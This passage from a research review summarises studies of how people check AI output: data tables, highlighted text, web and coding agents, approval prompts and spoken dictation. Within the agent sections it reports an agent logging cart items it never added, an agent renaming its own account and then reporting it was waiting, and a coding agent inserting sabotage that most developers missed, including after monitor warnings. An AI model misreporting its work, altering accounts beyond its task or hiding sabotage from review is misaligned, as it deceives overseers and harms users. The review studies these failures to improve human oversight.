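- **Pay.** Half the people could win a bonus of £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Neither first impressions nor the bonus meaningfully affected performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong claims. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so this is weak evidence about incentives in general.

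People who had to type the correct figure flagged fewer claims, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who only had to flag, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. In signal detection terms, this looks like a stricter criterion for flagging, with little change in sensitivity.

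That is still a bad trade for a company that mainly wants to stop wrong figures getting through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that people don't make more work for themselves by noticing a problem. In the manager's case, a one-click "check this" button could do the same, if someone else then opened the contract.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, such as one with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. On one table, the AI's claim was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know an accounting distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it. Making those figures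 more prominent would not have helped much, since people needed to know the rule.

People also spent about the same time on wrong claims as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), which is what one would expect of silent errors.

About 1,230 of the participants had filled in a survey of their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism was the strongest predictor of performance in the study, but the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate. The study also had no group working without AI claims, so it can't show whether the claims made people worse at reading the tables.

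### Does a wrong label attract attention?

If people unconsciously notice that a label is wrong, the label might draw their attention before they decide anything. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) tested this idea in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*. They hoped to detect "healthy distrust", a careful attitude that falls short of rejecting the AI outright, by measuring visual attention.

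Participants learned to sort line drawings into two types using rules about colour, curve and proportions. The main experiment had usable data from 49 people. They saw two drawings at a time with a label supposedly from an AI, which they knew was imaginary. The label could be right for both drawings, wrong for both or right for only one. Both drawings then flickered, up to a tenth of a second apart, and people had to say which had flickered first. After that, they had three seconds per drawing to judge whether the label was correct.

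The flicker task measures attention because people tend to see an event sooner if they are attending to it. The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate each person's capacity (how many flickers per second they could process) and weight (the share of that capacity that went to one of the two drawings) from their answers.

When one label was right and the other wrong, the weight on the wrongly labelled drawing was 0.50, with a plausible range of 0.49 to 0.51. People attended to both drawings equally, so the wrong label did not draw their attention.

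Capacity was slightly lower when both labels were wrong (106 flickers per second) than when both were right (112). The plausible range for the difference included zero, and Peters and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. The difference is also tiny in practice, because under their model, if one drawing flickers a sixtieth of a second before the other, people will pick the right one about 80% of the time at the higher capacity and 79% at the lower. People whose capacity dropped more were no better at judging the labels.

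In both experiments, people attended more to the drawings that were easier to classify, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The time limit may have encouraged people to concentrate on drawings they could judge quickly. The easier drawings were also mostly blue, which stood out slightly more from the background. If people reading AI output under time pressure do the same, they will look less at the harder parts, where checking is most needed.

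On some trials, the researchers also gave people a button to postpone a judgement and see the drawing again later. Only 12 people used it. Postponing a difficult check might help someone who is busy, but offering the option does not seem to be enough to make people take it.

### Highlighting doubtful words

Errors do not stand out, so a designer can try to make them more noticeable. One method is uncertainty highlighting, in which an interface tints the words or pieces of code most likely to be wrong. The value of the highlighting depends on how the software chooses what to tint.

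The simplest choice is to use the language model's own probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing among the likely ones. The interface can tint every token that the model gave a low probability.

A low probability often has nothing to do with an error, though. The model may have split the probability between "inform" and "notify", or between two equally good variable names. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong fact. Thirty days is a common notice period, so a model could wrongly write "30 days" in the manager's summary with high probability, and the tint would not mark the error.

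An alternative is to predict which words a person would need to correct. Developers can train a second model on people's past edits to AI output, then use it to tint passages that resemble the ones people changed. Such a model can learn that people rarely replace "inform" with "notify" but often fix dates. However, the edits cover only the errors people noticed. If reviewers regularly overlook wrong notice periods, the model will learn to leave them unmarked.

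To compare the two methods, suppose a 1,000-word summary contains 10 wrong words and a reader needs 10 seconds to check each tinted word.

| | Low model probability | Likely need for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words tinted | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong words among them | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct words tinted | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Time to check every tinted word | 17 minutes | 5 minutes |

The second method does better on all three results here because the numbers are based on the assumption that it predicts errors better. With poor correction records, it could do worse. A designer has to measure all three results, not just the errors caught.

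Readers may treat untinted words as safe whichever method the designer chooses, as people did with the pictures that had no box. Matzen and colleagues suggest marking possible targets even when the model has low confidence, because people can check a false mark more easily than find a missed target. A graded tint, darker for more doubtful words, might soften the contrast between marked and unmarked text. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reported in 2017 that graded computer marks can be more effective than all-or-nothing ones in visual search.

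In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, supplied a probability that each statement was true. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm to their judgement.

Relying too little on the AI was a larger problem than automation bias. When the AI was confident, people gave too much weight to their own opinions and would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. Showing people the AI's probability still made them more accurate than showing them nothing. A three-level version, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the full probability.

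The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people only the uncertain ones. People judged those about as well without seeing the AI's probability as with it. This suggests that a measure of uncertainty is most useful for choosing what people should check, and adds little to the check itself. Under this arrangement, nobody catches the AI's confident errors. Agarwal and colleagues accepted that because, in their task, having people check the confident statements too would have introduced more errors than it removed. A company might not accept it if a single confident error could be very expensive.

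### Second tasks and time limits

None of the studies by Matzen, Beck, Peters and their colleagues compared people checking AI output with and without a second task. Peters and colleagues gave every participant a second task, the flicker judgement, and a three-second limit on each check. Their experiment therefore can't show how many more errors people would have caught with more time or without the flicker judgement.

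The people checking emissions figures had far more time, averaging 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later table. They still accepted most of the errors that required knowledge of the rules to detect. Someone checking a summary during a call would rarely have 48 seconds of undivided attention for one number.

Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on what the AI suggests. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that time limits strengthened anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, in decisions made with AI. For the manager, the anchor would be the 30 days in the summary, and she would be less likely to move away from it if she had to decide before her colleague finished a sentence.

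False marks may also do more harm when people are busy. In the search experiments, people could dismiss a false box with one look, and most of the harm came from missed Ts. But in a 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues, people had to keep up a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system, and they performed worse when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. When the aid tended to miss things, people watched the raw data themselves. When it tended to give false alarms, they had to stop and check each alert, which slowed them down, and they also made more errors on genuine alerts.

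## Supervising computer-use and coding agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by clicking through websites or editing and running code. People often give it an instruction, do something else while it works, and come back to judge the result. They have more to check than someone reading a summary, because the agent may have opened the wrong website or guessed at a missing fact twenty steps before it answered. Most agents leave a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons that often includes screenshots, but checking it can take longer than doing the task by hand.

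### Three web tasks at once

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to run three web tasks at the same time. They used Magentic-UI, a real agent that works in a web browser and made its own mistakes. The tasks were to:

- add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart
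- find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and save them in an alphabetical file
- work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits

The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task, excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

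These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the agent. They don't show how often people missed the agent's errors, because nobody counted all of those errors. No comparison group ran one task at a time, so we can't tell how many failures came from divided attention.

In the failed pizza order, the user had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two. The user read the log and believed it. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on screen.

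The aquarium errors were harder to see. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and the saving is the cost of four visits at the day rate minus the cost of the passes. With invented prices of $40 for an adult, $30 for the older child, nothing for the toddler and $400 for the passes, it comes to:

4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − 400 = $40

In six of the twelve attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. If it guessed $20 instead of $30, the saving would come to:

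4 × (40 + 40 + 20) − 400 = $0

The family would conclude that the passes were not worth buying. The arithmetic is right and $20 is a believable child's price, so nothing about the answer looks odd. Only three people noticed that the agent had estimated the price, and none of them got the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could claim different prices. If residents paid $5 less per ticket in the example, four visits would cost $380, which is $20 less than the passes. Only two people noticed this assumption. The agent had prompted one about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

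Errors like these resemble the missed Ts in the search experiments. Nothing on the screen marks them, and to catch them the user has to think of a question that the agent's output didn't include.

People did not always check the problems they noticed. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to follow them up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and chose to trust it anyway.

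Eight of the twelve participants said they would want to leave the agent running and do other work, largely because it was slow. But they found it hard to resume following its work when they came back, since the trace was long and repetitive.

### Summarising what the agent did

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways of presenting a trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished jobs one at a time and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They had no second task. The answers came from real runs of the agent, but the researchers made the summaries by hand:

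- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes.
- The citation design was a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
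| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column of results comes from only 23 judgements per design, of which people got 9, 12 and 15 right. Each design had its own tasks, so the specification may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. People also spent about two minutes longer on the specification.

There is still good reason to think the flowchart was a poor design for catching errors. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the aquarium task, opening the ticket page, reading the prices and multiplying by four is a sensible plan. A flowchart of that plan looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, but a list of assumptions can show that it guessed.

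For the final study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with one close to the standard. Half the answers were wrong. People again had no second task, and there was a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They could search the web, and many simply redid the task.

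People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the standard one. The difference is medium-sized, but the study had so few participants that the true effect could range from a large speed-up to a slight slowdown. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the standard one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful gain.

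The results are more discouraging when we separate hits from false alarms. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting two right answers that had been rejected with the standard interface.

The new interface also made people more confident when they missed an error. Their average confidence in these judgements rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they correctly accepted a right answer, their average confidence was 5.0 with the standard interface and 4.7 with the new one. So with the standard interface, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that difference disappeared with the new interface. This matters because a busy reviewer might use her doubts to decide what to check again later.

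The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks were partly responsible. When the agent's trace wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick.

### Silent defects in code

Programmers can test an agent's code by running it, which the manager can't do with her summary, but code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks, which they did one at a time with no secondary task. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two, its code had a silent defect that broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers planned the defects in advance and told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

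One task was to total members' charges and subtract their refunds. The silent defect was that the code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would, because the code would return $50 instead of zero.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what went wrong in the other 43:

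| How the check failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these 43 tasks, people were already doing more than they had to, so a general alert to check the code would probably have achieved little. People in the 28 tasks in the second and third rows were willing to test the code but did not know what to test. In many of those tasks, it might have helped to alert them to the specific requirement at risk, such as subtracting refunds in the billing task.

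People also did not realise that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 across tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find the outputs that need further review.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than people with less.

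People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

Software that could detect when a reviewer's attention had lapsed could send her a cue at that moment. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither the gaze data nor the watch data reliably distinguished the tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they didn't. Typing was a better indicator. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that treated a pause in typing as a sign of inattention might therefore interrupt the people who were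 checking most carefully.

### After a visible failure

People easily spotted the agent's errors when the automatic checks failed. Dissanayake and colleagues also wanted to know whether a visible failure would make people check the agent's later work more carefully.

Overall, seeing a visible failure did not seem to make people more likely to fix silent defects afterward. They fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. But they fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, and in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between.

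Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success may undo this. This is plausible, and some of the regular AI users they had interviewed beforehand described something similar. One said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

The evidence for this is weak, however. Only six people had a correct task in between, and they faced a different mix of silent defects from the other group. The mix matters a great deal because some defects were about nine times as easy to fix as others. The contrast survived a statistical adjustment for task difficulty. But if the extra care had simply worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39% of the defects, as they did before any visible failure. They fixed only 9%, for no obvious reason, so chance is more likely to be part of the explanation.

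The change between the first three tasks and the last three was larger and better supported. After the first three, participants saw how their solutions had really performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they were better at recognising defects. This fits the flight-simulator research, which suggested that telling people about the errors they missed might improve their checking. However, every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

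### Several agents and one developer

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents at work. Twelve worked for the same large technology company. The developers used real agents and had other work to do, but interviews can't measure how many errors the developers caught.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning as it appeared, and the others skimmed it. They tended to step in when they noticed an indirect sign of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They put more effort into planning the task with the agent and reviewing the result.

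They took shortcuts when reviewing. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, much as people had trusted a reasonable-looking flowchart. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though code with the silent defects also passed its tests. They also skimmed summaries of changes and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. Asking the agent to fix one mistake could mean reviewing all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else.

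Developers took these shortcuts selectively. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, provided the developer can tell in advance which errors will matter.

These interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and they provide little evidence about supervising several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly did this. On average, they estimated doing 45% of their coding with several AI sessions running in parallel, typically three. They had started doing this to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent, but one developer running five or six said he was now "pretty much always answering questions from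 the machine" or redirecting it.

A person supervising several coding agents cannot read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents writing continuously would produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as one person could read it. The developers used logs, extra monitors and home-made dashboards to keep up, but they still failed to notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what.

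Long and colleagues built a tool for supervising several agents at once. It combined a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and an ambient dashboard, which showed at a glance what each agent was doing and which ones needed attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed work items 63% faster and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort and that they switched between them less. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

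The dashboard shows an agent's state visually, but it was only one part of the tool, so we don't know how much it contributed. The results cover completed work and people's own ratings, and do not show that anyone caught more errors.

An agent's status can be a poor guide to whether its work is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A dashboard could show a supervisor that this agent was stuck, but she could not learn from "waiting for a reply" that it had altered an account.

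Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using another language model to annotate them. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, long before the failure was visible. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

A separate program could look for such contradictions and alert a supervisor early. No humans supervised these runs, so we don't know how people would have responded to the alerts. Wang and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often a successful run would trigger an alert.

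### Approval requests and warnings

Many agents stop and ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. An approval request is hard to miss, since the agent does nothing until the user answers. But the user can click "allow" without understanding what the agent is about to do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information that users needed. For example, it might display a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code hidden in that file.

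Even a user who read every request would have a difficult job. Reading 300 requests at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. Suppose three of them were dangerous. By the earlier formula for rare errors, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would have only about a 10% chance of catching each dangerous request if she weighed a missed danger and a false alarm equally. Deleting the wrong files is usually far worse than refusing a harmless command, but a user who has just approved 200 harmless commands may easily forget this.

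Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Participants said they considered how risky an action was and whether it fitted the task, and that they looked less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. The researchers warn that someone who keeps approving a type of action may be tired of the requests rather than happy with the action, so software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. They recommend that requests make the consequences clear and show whether the user can undo them.

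In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action individually, some had an AI model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than the other two methods. Most of the actions that went too far had explicit approval from a person at the time.

Interrupting people only when something looks wrong does not ensure that they act on the warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitoring program gave an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and they reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The warnings may well have helped, since 56% is much lower than 94%. Sabotage differs from an honest mistake because the agent may offer a plausible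 cover story, but the developers who were warned needed only to take the warning seriously.

### Sound and touch

The cues discussed so far are all visual, as is most of a developer's other work. If multiple-resource theory is right, a developer reading code should notice a tone or a vibration more easily than another mark on the screen. Such cues are worth trying with agents, but there appears to be no published experiment on whether vibrations help people catch a language model's errors. The closest studies of sound are about robots and forecasts.

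In *Hearing the Robot's Mind* (2024), a robot offered people chocolate while making sounds that changed with its state. The participants, who were not looking for errors, agreed that they could relate the sounds to what the robot was doing. The average rating was 4.3 out of 5 among those who watched a video and 4.1 among those who met the robot.

*The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) comes closer to supervision. Fifty people in virtual reality had several things to do at once. They managed a team of robots, labelled dangerous objects and redirected the robots when their data were incomplete. The experiment compared two sound designs but had no silent condition, so it can't show how much sound helped.

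The nearest example of a sound for doubtful output comes from *Sounds Uncertain* (2026), in which people designed sounds to accompany a chart of past and predicted temperatures, adjusting them until they felt uncertain or neutral. This could help a designer choose a tone for a doubtful answer, but the study did not test whether listeners would check that answer or find a mistake in it.

A useful experiment would have developers supervise three agents while reviewing code of their own. A detector would flag some of the agents' silent defects and a few correct outputs. One group of developers would get each flag as a mark on a dashboard, another as a tone and a third as a vibration, and half of each group would also get a few words about what to check. The researchers would count the defects that people fixed, the correct outputs that they rejected and the errors in their own review. The experiment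 would show whether people notice tones and vibrations more often than dashboard marks. It would also show whether noticing a flag helps much without the explanation, which is uncertain given how many programmers checked the wrong thing.

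## Checking AI output by ear

People listen to AI output when their eyes are busy or they cannot see. For example, a driver might have a phone read back a dictated message, or a blind person might have an app describe a photograph. The listener has to find errors in the speech itself, whereas a warning tone only signals that there may be something to check.

Suppose the manager has the contract summary read aloud as she walks to a meeting. At 200 words per minute, a typical speed for a synthetic voice, a 1,000-word summary takes five minutes, and the words "thirty days" take about 0.6 seconds. If a colleague speaks to her then, she will miss them and may not know it. She can't jump to the figures as she could on a page, or see how anything is spelled or laid out. Multiple-resource theory also predicts that a conversation will interfere more with a spoken summary than with a written one.

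*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reviews older research on how listening differs from reading. People tend to remember less of what they hear than of what they read, and some benefit less from hearing a passage again than from rereading it. One study found that listeners concentrated best on recordings 30 seconds to two minutes long. These findings come mostly from students who were trying to learn the material. González and colleagues expect the limit to be much shorter for someone using a voice assistant on the move.

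### Dictation errors

The most direct measurements come from dictation. In the experiments below, people checked the real output of AI speech recognisers and had no second task.

*Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018) reports four studies, which are also covered in Hong's dissertation, *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users’ Interactions With Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition*. In the first study, 24 people read short phrases aloud to a tablet. A synthetic voice then read back what the speech recogniser had written, and people reported any differences. They found only 44% of the errors, even though the original phrase stayed on the screen. About a fifth of the errors they reported were not errors.

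Many of the missed errors sounded almost like the original. Among native English speakers, 58% of the misses involved several words that ran together, such as "stormy doubles" for "storm redoubles". Another 31% involved single words, such as "acquire" for "inquire".

People were better at judging whether a phrase contained any error. Native speakers judged 85% of phrases correctly and non-native speakers 76%. These figures overstate how well listeners detected errors, because most phrases had none. In the set of 600 phrases that Hong and Findlater reused in their later studies, 32% contained an error, so a listener who never reported one would have been right 68% of the time.

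Background noise made no clear difference, but Hong and Findlater suspect that the recorded street noise, which was 10 decibels quieter than the voice, was too quiet to matter. Noise is also a much weaker test of divided attention than a conversation, which the listener has to understand and answer.

The other three studies tested simple changes to the voice. People missed more errors at 300 words per minute than at 200, but slowing the voice further to 100 made no significant difference. At 200 words per minute, adding 150-millisecond pauses between words raised the share of errors found by about a third but nearly doubled the length of the recording.

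A one-millisecond pause worked about as well as a longer one. Nobody can hear a silence that short, but it stops the synthesiser from running one word into the next. Even these pauses made the recordings about 45% longer, so the extra time could also have helped. That seems less likely, because playing each phrase twice added even more time and did not help; a listener who mishears "stormy doubles" the first time will probably mishear it again.

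### Does experience with synthetic speech help?

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud, several times a day, so they might be better than sighted people at hearing errors. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, Hong, Vaing and colleagues (2020) tested this with 12 blind and 12 sighted people. The participants composed short messages aloud on an iPhone with a blank screen, heard each message read back once and described any errors.

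Blind people, who were the experienced listeners, identified 42% of the errors and sighted people 38%, which is not a significant difference. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and the average age was 50 for the blind participants and 22 for the sighted ones. Age could have hidden some benefit of experience.

The type of error mattered more than the type of listener:

| What the recogniser did | Example | Errors identified |
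|---|---|---|
| Changed a name to a similar-sounding word | "Carol" became "Cara" | 35 of 54 (65%) |
| Left out words | | 27 of 46 (59%) |
| Used a homophone | "owe you" became "OU" | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Made another similar-sounding change | "I'll" became "I will" | 37 of 135 (27%) |
| Added words | | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Got an apostrophe wrong | "doctor's" became "doctors" | 0 of 5 |

Similar sounds explain only part of the problem, because people identified 37% of the errors that sounded like the original words and only 45% of those that didn't. They also had to remember exactly what they had said, without a reminder on the screen. One blind participant knew there were mistakes at the beginning and end of a message, but "anything in the middle was fuzzy".

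Longer messages seemed to make this worse. On open questions, the messages averaged 53 words instead of 23, and people identified only 25% of the errors. There were only three of these questions, and they always came last, so tiredness could have contributed.

Unlike the people who searched pictures for missed Ts, people checking dictation noticed omissions more often than additions, presumably because they knew what they had meant to say. The manager did not write the contract, so she would have no such memory to help her notice a missing clause.

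People had little idea how many errors they were missing. For more than 96% of the short messages, they were "certain" or "very certain" that they had found every error. They found fewer of the errors when they were very certain (37%) than when they were certain (46%). Hong and colleagues suggest that complacency may have played a part, because the recogniser got only about 4% of words wrong. The study did not vary the recogniser's accuracy, so it can't show whether people missed errors because they were complacent or because the errors were hard to hear.

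### Slowing down the doubtful parts

A speech recogniser usually produces a confidence score along with its text. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) used this score to change how a synthetic voice read the text back. Forty-eight online participants each dictated 40 sentences to Google's recogniser, heard each result once and judged whether it was correct. The voice normally spoke at 200 words per minute and slowed to 140.

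| Playback | Sentences judged correctly | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always at normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep before the sentence when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences was significantly better than slowing all of them, but not significantly better than normal speed or the beep.

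The beep is closest to the warning cues discussed earlier. It signaled that a sentence might be wrong but didn't indicate which word to listen for, and it added a second to the recording. The slower voice gave the same warning and also made the words easier to follow, which may be why it scored higher, if the difference was real.

Another possible explanation is that people did better partly by trusting the slower voice as a sign of an error. In a pilot study, the confidence threshold flagged 85% of the wrong sentences and 25% of the right ones. If it performed as well in the main experiment, someone who ignored the words and answered "wrong" whenever the voice slowed down would have scored between 75% and 85%. To test this explanation, we would need to know how often people caught the wrong sentences that played at normal speed, which Nowrin and Vertanen did not report separately.

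People who had to point out the errors found 49% of them across all four conditions. They found 62% of missing words but only 2% of added ones. As in the study by Hong and colleagues, they did not find the task hard, and at least 86% in each condition agreed that errors were easy to identify.

Recognisers and synthetic voices have improved since these experiments, so the percentages may not hold today. Nowrin and Vertanen published in 2025 but ran their experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic. A better recogniser leaves fewer errors to catch, but research on rare signals suggests that people may miss a larger share of them. A clearer voice might help listeners tell "storm redoubles" from "stormy doubles", but homophones such as "sight" and "site" would still sound the same.

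### Spoken and written answers

Unlike someone checking dictation, a person who asks a voice assistant a question usually doesn't know what the output should say. González and colleagues tested whether hearing or reading the evidence for an answer helps people decide whether to accept it. The answers came from a real question-answering model, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions people had typed into Google. It was a leading system in 2020, but unlike today's language models, it gave answers only a few words long.

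Each of about 525 people online judged 40 answers, half of which were wrong. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting an answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected bonus for accepting it is:

15p − 15(1 − p) = 15(2p − 1) cents

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so the best policy was to accept any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. The bonus did not reward extra caution or extra trust.

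Some people heard only the answer, or the answer with the model's confidence. Others also heard a sentence from Wikipedia, a whole passage or a short summary written by the researchers. Two more groups read the sentence or the passage on a screen.

All three kinds of evidence helped listeners more than the confidence score alone. The single sentence worked best for listeners, while the whole passage worked best for readers. People judged answers significantly more accurately when they read the passage than when they listened to it, which took 30 to 40 seconds. Testing these formats only on a screen could therefore lead a designer to choose the wrong one for a smart speaker.

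Evidence also led people to accept wrong answers. Suppose someone asks who voices the Joker in *The Lego Batman Movie* and the assistant wrongly answers "Will Arnett", who voices Batman. If it then reads out a genuine sentence listing the film's cast, the listener hears Arnett's name in a reliable source and may take it as confirmation. A reader could make the same mistake, but could also reread the sentence and see that it doesn't match actors to characters.

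The experiment probably makes evidence look somewhat more useful than it is. González and colleagues removed questions for which the model was right but the evidence failed to support its answer. In real use, such evidence could lead people to reject right answers. The study also had no group that read the answer without evidence, so it can't show whether people judge such an answer better when they read it than when they hear it. Participants had no second task, although people often use voice assistants because they are doing something else.

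González and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, which is different from asking how credible a voice sounds. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people's opinions of an explanation can be a misleading guide to the decisions they make with it. Similarly, people in the dictation studies rated errors as easy to hear and then missed about half of them. A survey comparing how much listeners trust spoken and written answers would therefore not show in which they catch more errors.

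### Descriptions of things the listener can't see

Checking an AI image description is harder for a blind person because the evidence is in the picture. Hong and Kacorri (2024) point out in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* that recognition systems can do well on carefully chosen test photographs but be much less useful in practice.

Blind people can check a description in several ways, each of which catches only some errors. Suppose an app identifies the can in a blind woman's hand as tomato soup. She can feel that it is a can, but not whether it contains soup or beans. She can't use touch at all to check a description of a distant object or a whole scene. Taking another photograph may help if the first was blurred. Trying another app may help if the first one is bad at reading labels, but not if the label faces away from the camera.

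Context can also mislead people. MacLeod and colleagues studied blind people's experience with computer-generated captions on social media and found that participants usually did not notice when a caption was wrong. When a caption did not fit the text of the post, they tended to think of a reason why both could be true instead of suspecting an error.

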